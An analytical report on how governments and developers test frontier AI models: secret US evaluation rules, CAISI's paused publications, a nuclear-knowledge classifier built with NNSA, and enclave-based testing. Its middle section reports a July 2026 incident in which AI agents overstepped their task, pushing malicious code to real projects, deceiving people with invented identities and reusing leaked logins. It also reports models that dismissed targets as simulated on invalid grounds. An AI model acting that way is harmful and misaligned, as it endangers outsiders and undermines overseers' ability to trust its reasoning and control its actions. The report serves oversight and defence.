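The companies had reasons to go along even without a licensing law. In the same month that Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could in effect shut down two of Anthropic's models through its licence requirement. Earlier in 2026, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Companies that saw both episodes might well treat a government request as an instruction. Anthropic appeared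 to comply with the White House's September request to hold new models back from AISI.

By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. The term describes fairly well how officials chose early users. It fits public release less well, since there is no confirmed case of the government using the framework to stop a company from putting a model on general sale.

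Officials have good reason to care about who gets early access. A model that finds flaws in software can help a power company repair its systems if the company gets it before attackers do. A developer choosing alone may prefer its largest customers, while the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models. But early access is also worth money to those who receive it. Critics of the unpublished rules warned that Washington might be deciding who gets a head start in the AI race, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Without published criteria for a trusted partner, a company that isn't chosen can't tell whether officials judged it insecure or favoured a competitor.

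### CAISI's publications and independence

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

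The reports had not resumed by 8 November, and members of Congress had been asking why since August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story also cited two unnamed former officials as saying that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office. A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The two accounts are consistent, but neither rests on a public document, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

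CAISI was in a weak position to resist. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. A new director lasted days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Critics told the Associated Press they worried that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since the president's attention may help the centre get models from companies but also make it harder to publish results that embarrass a company the president favours. With the reports on hold, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if officials softened or suppressed findings.

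### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed another set of voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". In November, ABC News noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

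Companies that police themselves keep their own weights, so the accord need not give anyone else custody of them. If the companies let independent auditors inspect their records and watch their tests, the accord could also provide a check by people outside the government, which the framework lacks. The value of that check would depend on the auditors, since a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one and keep the findings to itself.

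### Whom secret testing reassures

Some of the secrecy around the American process is easy to defend. If developers knew the questions in the NSA's benchmark, they could train a model to do badly on them to stay under the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the same questions which attacks American officials fear most. The names of the trusted partners are sensitive too, because each partner can use a powerful hacking model before most of the world has prepared for it. If the names were public, anyone who wanted to steal that access would know whom to target. In its October letter, the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

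The same reasons are less persuasive for the framework itself. Companies need to know how long a review takes, how the government will protect their models and what they can do if they disagree with a decision, and it is hard to see how publishing such rules would help an attacker. The seven pages may also contain details that could help one, perhaps including some about the threshold, but officials could redact those and release the rest. However, they told Protect Democracy that no part of the records could reasonably be separated and released.

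Governments can publish test results without revealing the test questions. AISI published Mythos Preview's scores within a week of the model's announcement, and AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly published results on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. A government may sometimes need to delay a result until companies have repaired the flaws a model can exploit. That would justify delaying a particular model's results by weeks, but CAISI's pause has covered all its reviews and had lasted about five months when the Associated Press story appeared.

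Because of this secrecy, a hospital deciding whether to use a new model, or an allied government deciding how quickly to update its computers, learns nothing from the government's tests. Neither can assume that a released model passed, because taking part is voluntary and the government hasn't published a list of the models it has examined. Members of Congress are in much the same position unless officials brief them. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret terms known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for mistakes that openness could prevent.

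Mistakes are the more practical worry for anyone who trusts the officials involved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that no outsider can catch an error, because the NSA's director has the final say both on the standard and on whether a model meets it. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The paper describes the added time and cost as manageable.

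This proposal would let someone other than the NSA check the quality of the test questions while keeping them secret. The research centres would not be fully independent, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be better placed to find a technical mistake than to resist political pressure. Still, if a centre publicly stated that it had examined the benchmark and found it sound, outsiders would have more assurance than they have now. The government could allow such a statement without releasing any test questions or asking a developer for its weights.

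## Models with safeguards switched off: the AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

AISI and CAISI both test models with safeguards switched off. This need not give anyone else custody of the weights, but the account testers use to reach such a model must be protected, because a thief could misuse it. In July 2026, AISI found that models reached through such an account could cause trouble even when no one had stolen it.

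### Why testers want the safeguards off

Testers ask for models with safeguards switched off because a model's refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task, and safeguards that hold today may fail after release. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, switching the classifiers off lets the institute measure the most a model can do. A developer can switch classifiers off for one account and leave them on for everyone else, whereas refusal training changes the model's weights.

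Classifiers can also hide harmful behaviour that nobody asked the model for. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI explains that it turned off cyber classifiers, which are built to block unauthorised activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

Private testers also run models without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for this kind of test. Some customers have similar access, because Mythos 5 ships without the classifiers built into Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Attackers therefore have reason to steal accounts from private testers and these customers as well as from AISI.

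### What a stolen login gives a thief

A tester's software usually logs in with a token, a string of characters used in place of a password. Anyone who has the token can use the account. Hurel and colleagues cite a theft that Google's threat-intelligence staff reported in August 2025. Thieves had stolen the tokens of Drift, an AI chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. They used the tokens to take large volumes of those companies' data. According to Salesloft, which owns Drift, the thieves mainly wanted more passwords and keys.

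A thief with a tester's token can use the unprotected model on the developer's chips until the developer cancels the login, but doesn't get a copy of the weights. Other criminals would first have to get around the safeguards, and might lose their accounts while trying.

The theft of a testing account is also harder to spot. A long series of requests for ways to break into a company would stand out on an ordinary account, but it is routine for a cyber tester. The developer has to rely on other signs, such as where the requests come from and how many there are.

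### The incident

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two of its practice networks, one of them new. It asked AI agents, models that use software tools to work through many steps by themselves, to find a protected piece of data. It made 122 runs with seven models. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from AISI's other systems.

AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download the tools a human attacker would use.

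On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AISI stopped all related tests, isolated the machines and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It contained the incident within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed.

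AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. The breakdown by model is derived from AISI's figures and those in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

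These numbers don't measure how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in a fresh test, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. GPT-5.6 Sol's actions in the incident included reusing login tokens that another agent had left behind, according to OpenAI's account in CyberScoop.

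Most of the conduct aimed to get real people, or their AI tools, to accept or run malicious code, and some of it used invented identities to deceive them. The most serious attempts failed. The targeted project's maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It also concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

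AISI says no model escaped its sandbox. None of the agents tried to break out or to attack the institute's own systems. They did not need to, because AISI had given them the internet connection they used.

### AISI's account of the causes

According to AISI, the agents acted this way to finish the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. They kept looking for ways to reach the hidden data, and some of the ways they found involved people outside the test.

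The task was hard, and in a number of runs an error in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour. This can't be the full explanation, because some agents also went beyond the task when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

AISI also blames its own precautions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It monitored its network in general but not the tests themselves as they ran. Finally, it had not told the agents to keep away from outsiders, an instruction it had not thought clearly necessary for models whose developers had trained them to behave well.

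An instruction would have been the easiest of these precautions and probably the least dependable. The errors in internet access and monitoring were more serious because those controls should work whatever a model does. Other testers made similar mistakes. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which its models got into real companies' systems during tests built by a single outside partner. The partner's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a private testing firm whose own tests had gone wrong, traces most of the problems it found to controls on internet access.

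### Repairs, and guidance for other testers

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to do three things before resuming them: control internet access more tightly, monitor each test live so that it could block an agent's actions, and rethink how it designed the tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and that most testing could resume. It described this as the first phase of the work.

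During the pause, AISI had found another way to test a model with its classifiers off. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in a full simulation, in which other language models simulated the computers and websites the agent dealt with, so nothing the agent did could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had.

Simulation is safer but less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may miss what a model could do for them. AISI has kept its practice networks. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest one AISI had built by 2 December. AISI will need harder tests for the next models, but its analysis suggests that hard tasks make this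 kind of misconduct more likely.

AISI also searched its records for earlier misconduct it might have missed. It had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts when iTnews reported on the incident. Such a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the company's four incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

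The developers responded cautiously at first. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted a statement from Anthropic calling for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses testers' requests to give models internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. Anthropic paused some outside evaluations, which suggests that a tester that loses developers' confidence may also lose access to their models.

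The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published official advice titled *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It covers tests in which a model has tools, logins or a network connection, or in which the tester has reduced or disabled its safeguards. The agency advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse whatever they give it, grant as few permissions as possible, and use short-lived logins that are easy to revoke. They should also rehearse an emergency shutdown and not rely solely on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards for protection. Most of this would have helped AISI in July. For example, an organisation that had considered how an agent might misuse an open internet connection would probably have thought of GitHub.

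### What the model's reasoning revealed

AISI could not say in August whether the agents had known they were dealing with real people. To investigate, it rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 in it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in July, but its grounds were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it answered that an attack would harm real people if the researchers asked it directly. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results.

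This weakens the most charitable explanation, that the model made an honest mistake about where it was. If it had, its answers to a direct question should have matched its conduct. The finding also complicates monitoring, because a reviewer who reads "this is only a simulation" in a model's reasoning may excuse what follows. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to still treat such conduct as important evidence.

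Anthropic published its own study on the same day, 23 October. The study found severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Both organisations judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested. A government relying on the results needs to know which explanation is right, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may not behave well in use.

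AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### An accident is not a theft

The incident is strong evidence that test environments can put outsiders at risk. A well-funded government institute gave capable agents an open connection, and for about three days nobody noticed that the agents were using it against outsiders. This happened without anyone breaking into the test environment or moving the weights. Anyone who runs such tests can now expect a model to sometimes act beyond its task.

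The incident is much weaker evidence about theft. AISI's report describes no stolen login and no attempt to take a model's weights. The agents never tried to leave their sandbox, so the incident didn't test how strong it was. It did show that AISI's security staff would react within minutes to traffic through Tor, which is mildly reassuring, since a thief also has to get data out. But the earlier activity had not triggered an alert, and a careful thief would avoid anything as conspicuous as Tor.

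The incident has little bearing on whether AISI could keep model weights secure, which would require different equipment and rules. Opponents of giving governments the weights could still cite it, arguing that an institute that let one judgment about risk go out of date might do the same with another. That is a reasonable worry about AISI's habits in July.

AISI's repairs would do little to stop someone who had stolen a login. The tighter internet controls and live monitoring apply to agents inside AISI's practice networks, but a thief could use the login from another computer and connect the model to their own tools, outside those controls. Defending against that requires protections on the account itself, most of which the developer has to build.

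### The risks that RUSI lists

Hurel and colleagues set out such defences in a RUSI report published in May 2026, two months before the incident. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from companies that build frontier models. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get to closed models, supported the project, though the report states that it doesn't necessarily represent Google's views. The report covers testing companies and independent researchers and excludes "government regulators or law enforcement", so it wasn't written with AISI or CAISI in mind. Most of its advice still applies to them, because a stolen government login works like any other stolen login.

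The report sorts the risks into seven categories. The last column of the table below applies each category to a tester who has API access to a model variant with its safeguards switched off but is not allowed to fine-tune it.

| Category | What happens | With a safeguards-off account |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone takes the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Only imitation is possible, and it takes a great many answers |
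| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | The answers reveal little |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model or its safety controls for every later user | Not possible |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards | Unnecessary where the safeguards are off |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | Saved transcripts may contain dangerous answers |
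| Credential compromise | Someone obtains the tester's login | The thief can use the unprotected model |
| Access persistence | The account still works after the test is over | The login stays worth stealing |

The report treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. It rates each risk as low, medium or high for each kind of access. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind in these ratings. Permission to ask questions and read the answers is among the least dangerous, with a high rating only for jailbreaks and a medium rating for weaponisation.

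Those ratings suit an ordinary account better than one with safeguards switched off, which the report does not rate separately. Someone who steals a safeguards-off login can misuse the model without a jailbreak, so a "medium" rating for weaponisation looks too low. The report describes its ratings as indicative, with the expectation that others will revise them.

The July incident doesn't fit any of the seven categories. Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaviour by the model itself as a separate risk, but they concentrate on people's deliberate or accidental actions. That focus was defensible in May, but a list written for testers now would need an eighth category for misbehaviour by the model.

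The controls they recommend come mostly from ordinary computer security. Four of them matter most for a login:

- Least privilege means that an account permits what the test requires and nothing more.
- A time limit makes the login expire automatically.
- Logging records each session so that someone can review it for anything odd.
- Revocation lets the developer cancel access early, and a checklist at the end of the test makes sure that no forgotten account remains.

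The report adds that testers should log in with a physical security key as well as a password, and that the developer should assess a tester's security before granting access. It makes developers responsible for the technical controls, such as automatic expiry, and makes developers and testers jointly responsible for most of the rest. It also suggests running models in secure enclaves, which encrypt what they process.

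### A tester's account, worked through

Suppose a developer opens an account for a government team that wants to measure how well a new model can hack. The account gives access to one version of the model, with the cyber classifiers off but the biology classifiers on. It doesn't allow fine-tuning and works only from the team's registered machines. It expires after 14 days and allows enough computing for 20 runs a day (both figures are invented). Either side can cancel the account immediately.

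At the end of the fourth day, a thief obtains the login. If they copied only the token, the restriction to registered machines stops them. But suppose they also control one of those machines and could do 1,000 runs a day if nothing limited them. The team notices after three days, about as long as the July activity lasted.

| Limits in force | Days of use | Runs a day | Most runs the thief can make |
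|---|---|---|---|
| None, on an account left open for a year | 361 | 1,000 | 361,000 |
| Expiry after 14 days | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expiry and a cap of 20 runs a day | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Expiry, the cap, and revocation after three days | 3 | 20 | 60 |

Expiry works even if nobody discovers the theft, while revocation only helps once somebody has noticed it. Without the cap, the thief could make 3,000 runs in those three days. The cap also makes discovery more likely, because the thief and the team share the same 20 runs and the team will soon find its own work refused. It also protects the developer against imitation, because 60 runs yield far too little material to train a rival model.

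Sixty runs could still do real damage. Mythos Preview succeeded in three in ten attempts on AISI's simulated company network. At that rate, someone who already had a way in would succeed about 18 times in 60 attempts against equally weak networks. In biology, a single good answer might be enough, and no practical cap on runs is low enough to prevent that. Limiting which safeguards are switched off does help. The team never needed the biology classifiers off, so this thief faces the same ones as any customer.

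Revoking the stolen login stops the thief from getting more answers, though they keep any they have already saved. The developer can also check the log to see what the thief asked for and warn the likely victims. Someone who had stolen the weights would have no expiry date or usage cap, and would leave no log with the developer.

Government testers are more likely to resist logging than any other control, because the records that would expose a thief also contain the testers' own questions.

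## Testing for nuclear weapons knowledge: the US nuclear security agency and Anthropic

The questions and correct answers in a test for nuclear weapons knowledge may be state secrets. An AI developer can't write such a test alone, because only officials with security clearance know which answers would help someone build a bomb. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop their spread. NNSA staff tested Anthropic's model, Claude, in a classified setting. The two organisations then built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

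### A test with secret answers

In cybersecurity, a tester can grade a model's work by running it and seeing whether the model gets into a practice network. Nobody can try out a bomb design that way, so whoever grades the answers must already know what works.

American law keeps most of that knowledge away from companies. Government information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if they worked it out from public sources. Zhang and Henderson give two examples in *AI "Born Secret"?*. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how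 to build a hydrogen bomb. Its author had also used public material, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts nobody had yet disclosed together. The court granted a preliminary order against publication.

Language models are good at combining scattered facts, so one could produce secret information that appeared nowhere in its training data. Anthropic's staff might not recognise such an answer as secret. If they did and wrote it into an answer key, the key could itself be secret. Zhang and Henderson think a model that gives out bomb-building instructions may well break the Act. Courts haven't settled the question, and the 1979 ruling doesn't bind other judges, but the possibility gives a developer a legal reason to want the government's help.

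NNSA can't simply tell Anthropic how it graded each of Claude's answers. If an official said that one answer was dangerous and a similar one was harmless, the company would learn which was technically right.

### Claude in a top-secret environment

Anthropic dates its formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet that April and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude by trying to get it to reveal information that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment before.

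About six months after the testing began, President Biden signed a national security memorandum. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), it officially directed NNSA to lead the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" from these tests with Anthropic, to protect sensitive nuclear information, according to the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. AISI, by contrast, gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards. A developer can fix a fault much faster after seeing the conversation that exposed it.

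Anthropic also doesn't test its models for nuclear weapons knowledge itself. When it releases a model, it therefore relies largely on officials to judge the nuclear risk, and they can't fully explain their judgment.

### Where Claude ran, and who had custody

Public accounts of the partnership do not state who had custody of the weights during the tests. Anthropic says only that the work took place in a secure environment. Axios reports that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use.

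Top-secret networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so testers on one probably couldn't reach Anthropic's ordinary servers. In that case, someone would have had to put a copy of the weights on the top-secret network. Amazon is the most likely host. It already ran Claude for commercial customers, so hosting the copy there would not necessarily have given another organization custody of the weights. If the copy ran on the Energy Department's own machines, the government may have had custody.

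The red-teaming both parties describe needs only black-box access to the model, so the tester does not need custody of the weights. The sealed setting mattered because it could keep the testers' questions from Anthropic. Secure enclaves can do this by technical means, while also hiding the weights from the tester.

### From warning signs to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the agency and Anthropic began building a tool to find people asking Claude about nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the work in August 2025, in the fullest public account of the partnership.

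NNSA first drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a classifier.

Anthropic and NNSA then tested the classifier. Real conversations would have made the best test, but Anthropic wanted to protect its users' privacy, so it used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of similar ones, some worrying and some harmless. Anthropic ran these synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

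| Material | Who started with it | What the other side received |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | NNSA staff could question it |
| Claude's weights | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Users' conversations | Anthropic | Nothing; synthetic prompts took their place |
| Synthetic prompts and the classifier's scores | Anthropic | The test results, for NNSA to check |
| Secret nuclear information | NNSA | Nothing |
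| Findings of the classified tests | NNSA | Overall measures and guidance |
| Risk indicators and example prompts | NNSA | A version that Anthropic's staff could read |

This exchange worked because the classifier's task is easier than the red team's. The classifier detects signs that someone is asking about weapons development, which does not require knowing whether Claude's answer is correct. NNSA could therefore help build it without revealing which designs work. But the list could contain only what NNSA was free to share, so the classifier might miss a question that only a weapons designer would recognize as suspicious.

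The classifier's scores also do not measure how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. The classified tests examined that, but Anthropic does not publish their results.

### The test scores

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test set had more than 300 prompts.

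Anthropic's account doesn't include the number of harmless prompts, but its percentages allow an estimate. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. It got 3.8% of all prompts wrong and missed 5.2% of the harmful ones, so harmful prompts made up about 73% of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2). A set of 300 would contain about 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

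Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80, and one that wrongly flags 3% would have about a 9% chance.

Even a 1% false-positive rate could make most flags wrong, because very few people who discuss nuclear subjects want to build a bomb. Suppose that users have 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, and that 20 of them are attempts to get help with a weapon (both figures are invented). The classifier would catch about 19 of the 20, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 54 would be correct. A company could have someone review 1,000 conversations, but it couldn't close 1,000 accounts based on those flags alone.

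The detection rate may also overstate how well the classifier works. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the final test reused prompts that had guided adjustments to the classifier, it would do better on them than on new ones. Anthropic's account doesn't mention a separate set of prompts reserved for the final test. Anthropic acknowledges that the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, whereas someone seeking a weapon has good reason to be unclear. AISI's red team got past Anthropic's biological classifiers by encoding the harmful exchange, and the published nuclear scores don't show how well this classifier would handle the same technique.

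### Real conversations

By August 2025 Anthropic was experimentally running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. Real conversations were more varied than the synthetic ones. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some users who were only discussing those events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, which has more context because it summarises many flagged conversations together.

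The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red team, which was testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the team didn't write the prompts for the classifier. However, it is only one example, and the prompts were deliberately concerning.

Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no rates. The company could count false alarms by reviewing what the classifier flagged. Misses are much harder to count, since someone would have to find the dangerous conversations by other means. Anthropic reported no case of the classifier catching a member of the public trying to make a weapon. Such people may be extremely rare, so the lack of reported cases isn't a sign that the classifier failed.

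### Other developers and other weapons

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, so that other developers could copy it. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes joint work on nuclear threats, tests and safeguards, and says the forum will publish material only after expert review. It names no other developer that has adopted the classifier, though one may have done so without announcing it.

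Another developer couldn't follow Anthropic from a description of the method alone, because the risk indicators came from NNSA. Zhang and Henderson doubt that informal conversations with the government can serve more than a handful of large laboratories, and they call for a clear process that smaller developers can use. The method also can't protect models whose weights anyone can download.

Anthropic also tests its models for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. CAISI worked with the company to red-team Claude Opus 4.5 over one week to see whether it could suggest accurate biological procedures and new ideas for threats. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had two specialists in defence against chemical weapons question the model. The company also runs classifiers for both fields, but its published accounts don't describe a government agency supplying indicators for them and checking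 their scores, as NNSA did for the nuclear classifier.

That exchange is less necessary in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is in scientific journals, so Anthropic can hire biologists and private testing firms to write questions and mark the answers. The nuclear method would be most useful where a government knows of a biological or chemical threat that it can't describe to outsiders. The Energy Department's laboratories could contribute there too. Los Alamos and several others belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, according to the department.

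### What each side must take on trust

NNSA helped design the classifier, but Anthropic runs it. Anthropic can change the share of traffic the classifier covers, raise the score needed for a flag, or switch it off, and NNSA might not notice.

A lapse in another of the company's safeguards shows that this is a practical concern. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic itself disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for those contractor chats over eleven months. This is not evidence that the nuclear classifier ever stopped running. But during those months, anyone outside the company who relied on the bioweapon filters would have been wrong about whether they were running on all chats.

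Anthropic's written commitments offer NNSA little protection. The company judged Claude Opus 4.5 against a threshold that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but no separate one for nuclear weapons. The company may well keep the nuclear classifier, but those thresholds don't require it to.

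NNSA could check the classifier for itself without holding any weights. It could send unclassified test prompts from ordinary accounts, without warning, and later ask Anthropic which ones the classifier had flagged. Anthropic's red team did much the same by accident. The company could still give a false answer, but lying to a government agency is riskier than letting a safeguard lapse.

Anthropic depends on NNSA too, and politics can interrupt the government's side of the work. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The order followed from the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its technology, specifically for autonomous weapons and surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department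 was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology, as reported by Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. It is unclear whether the nuclear testing survived that review. If it ended, a check on nuclear proliferation was lost, because Anthropic had no tests of its own to fall back on.

The public has to trust both organisations because it can't see the questions, the answers or the results. The figures for the classifier come from the company that built it, though NNSA checked the labels. Much of this secrecy is justified. If NNSA announced that a particular model gave good advice on weapons, anyone who wanted such advice would know which model to use. But NNSA could safely publish a list of the models it has tested, with dates, and state whether each developer acted on its guidance. Outsiders could then at least see whether a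 new model had gone on sale without NNSA testing it.

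## Testing inside secure enclaves: the 2024 and 2026 pilots

NNSA's testers kept their questions from Anthropic by working in a top-secret setting. Few testers have such a setting, and a developer whose model runs there has to trust the owners of the machines. A secure enclave, a part of a chip that encrypts what it processes, could protect both sides' secrets while requiring less trust between them. The developer loads its model into the enclave, the tester loads the questions, and neither sees what the other loaded. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for this, has organised two pilots, one in 2024 with stand-ins for the secret material and one in 2026 with a real commercial model.

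### Two secrets in one test

A tester who uses an ordinary API sends the developer every question in plain text. This is a problem even for unclassified questions, because if they end up in the data used to train the developer's next model, that model's score on the same test means little. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the second pilot, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research in which such leaks inflated scores, more so for larger models. They accept that contracts and promises not to keep records have long kept outside testers' questions confidential, but worry that a promise can't rule out an accident.

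The tester could instead ask for the weights and run the model privately, but then another party would hold the weights. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside tester has ever received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a set of questions secret. In practice, the tester usually gives up the secrecy of its questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argued that existing methods neglected testers' secrecy in particular.

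In a NIST testing programme, developers instead submit their models to a closed government testbed, which runs them on unseen data. The programme began with image analysis, and few developers would hand over a frontier model this way.

### How an enclave keeps data from the machine's owner

The owner of a rented computer can read whatever it is working on, and can also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and pass off the results as genuine.

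An enclave's defence against both begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which stays inside it, and a matching public key. It can sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip's signatures can be trusted only if the numbers stay secret, because anyone who learned them could forge its signatures.

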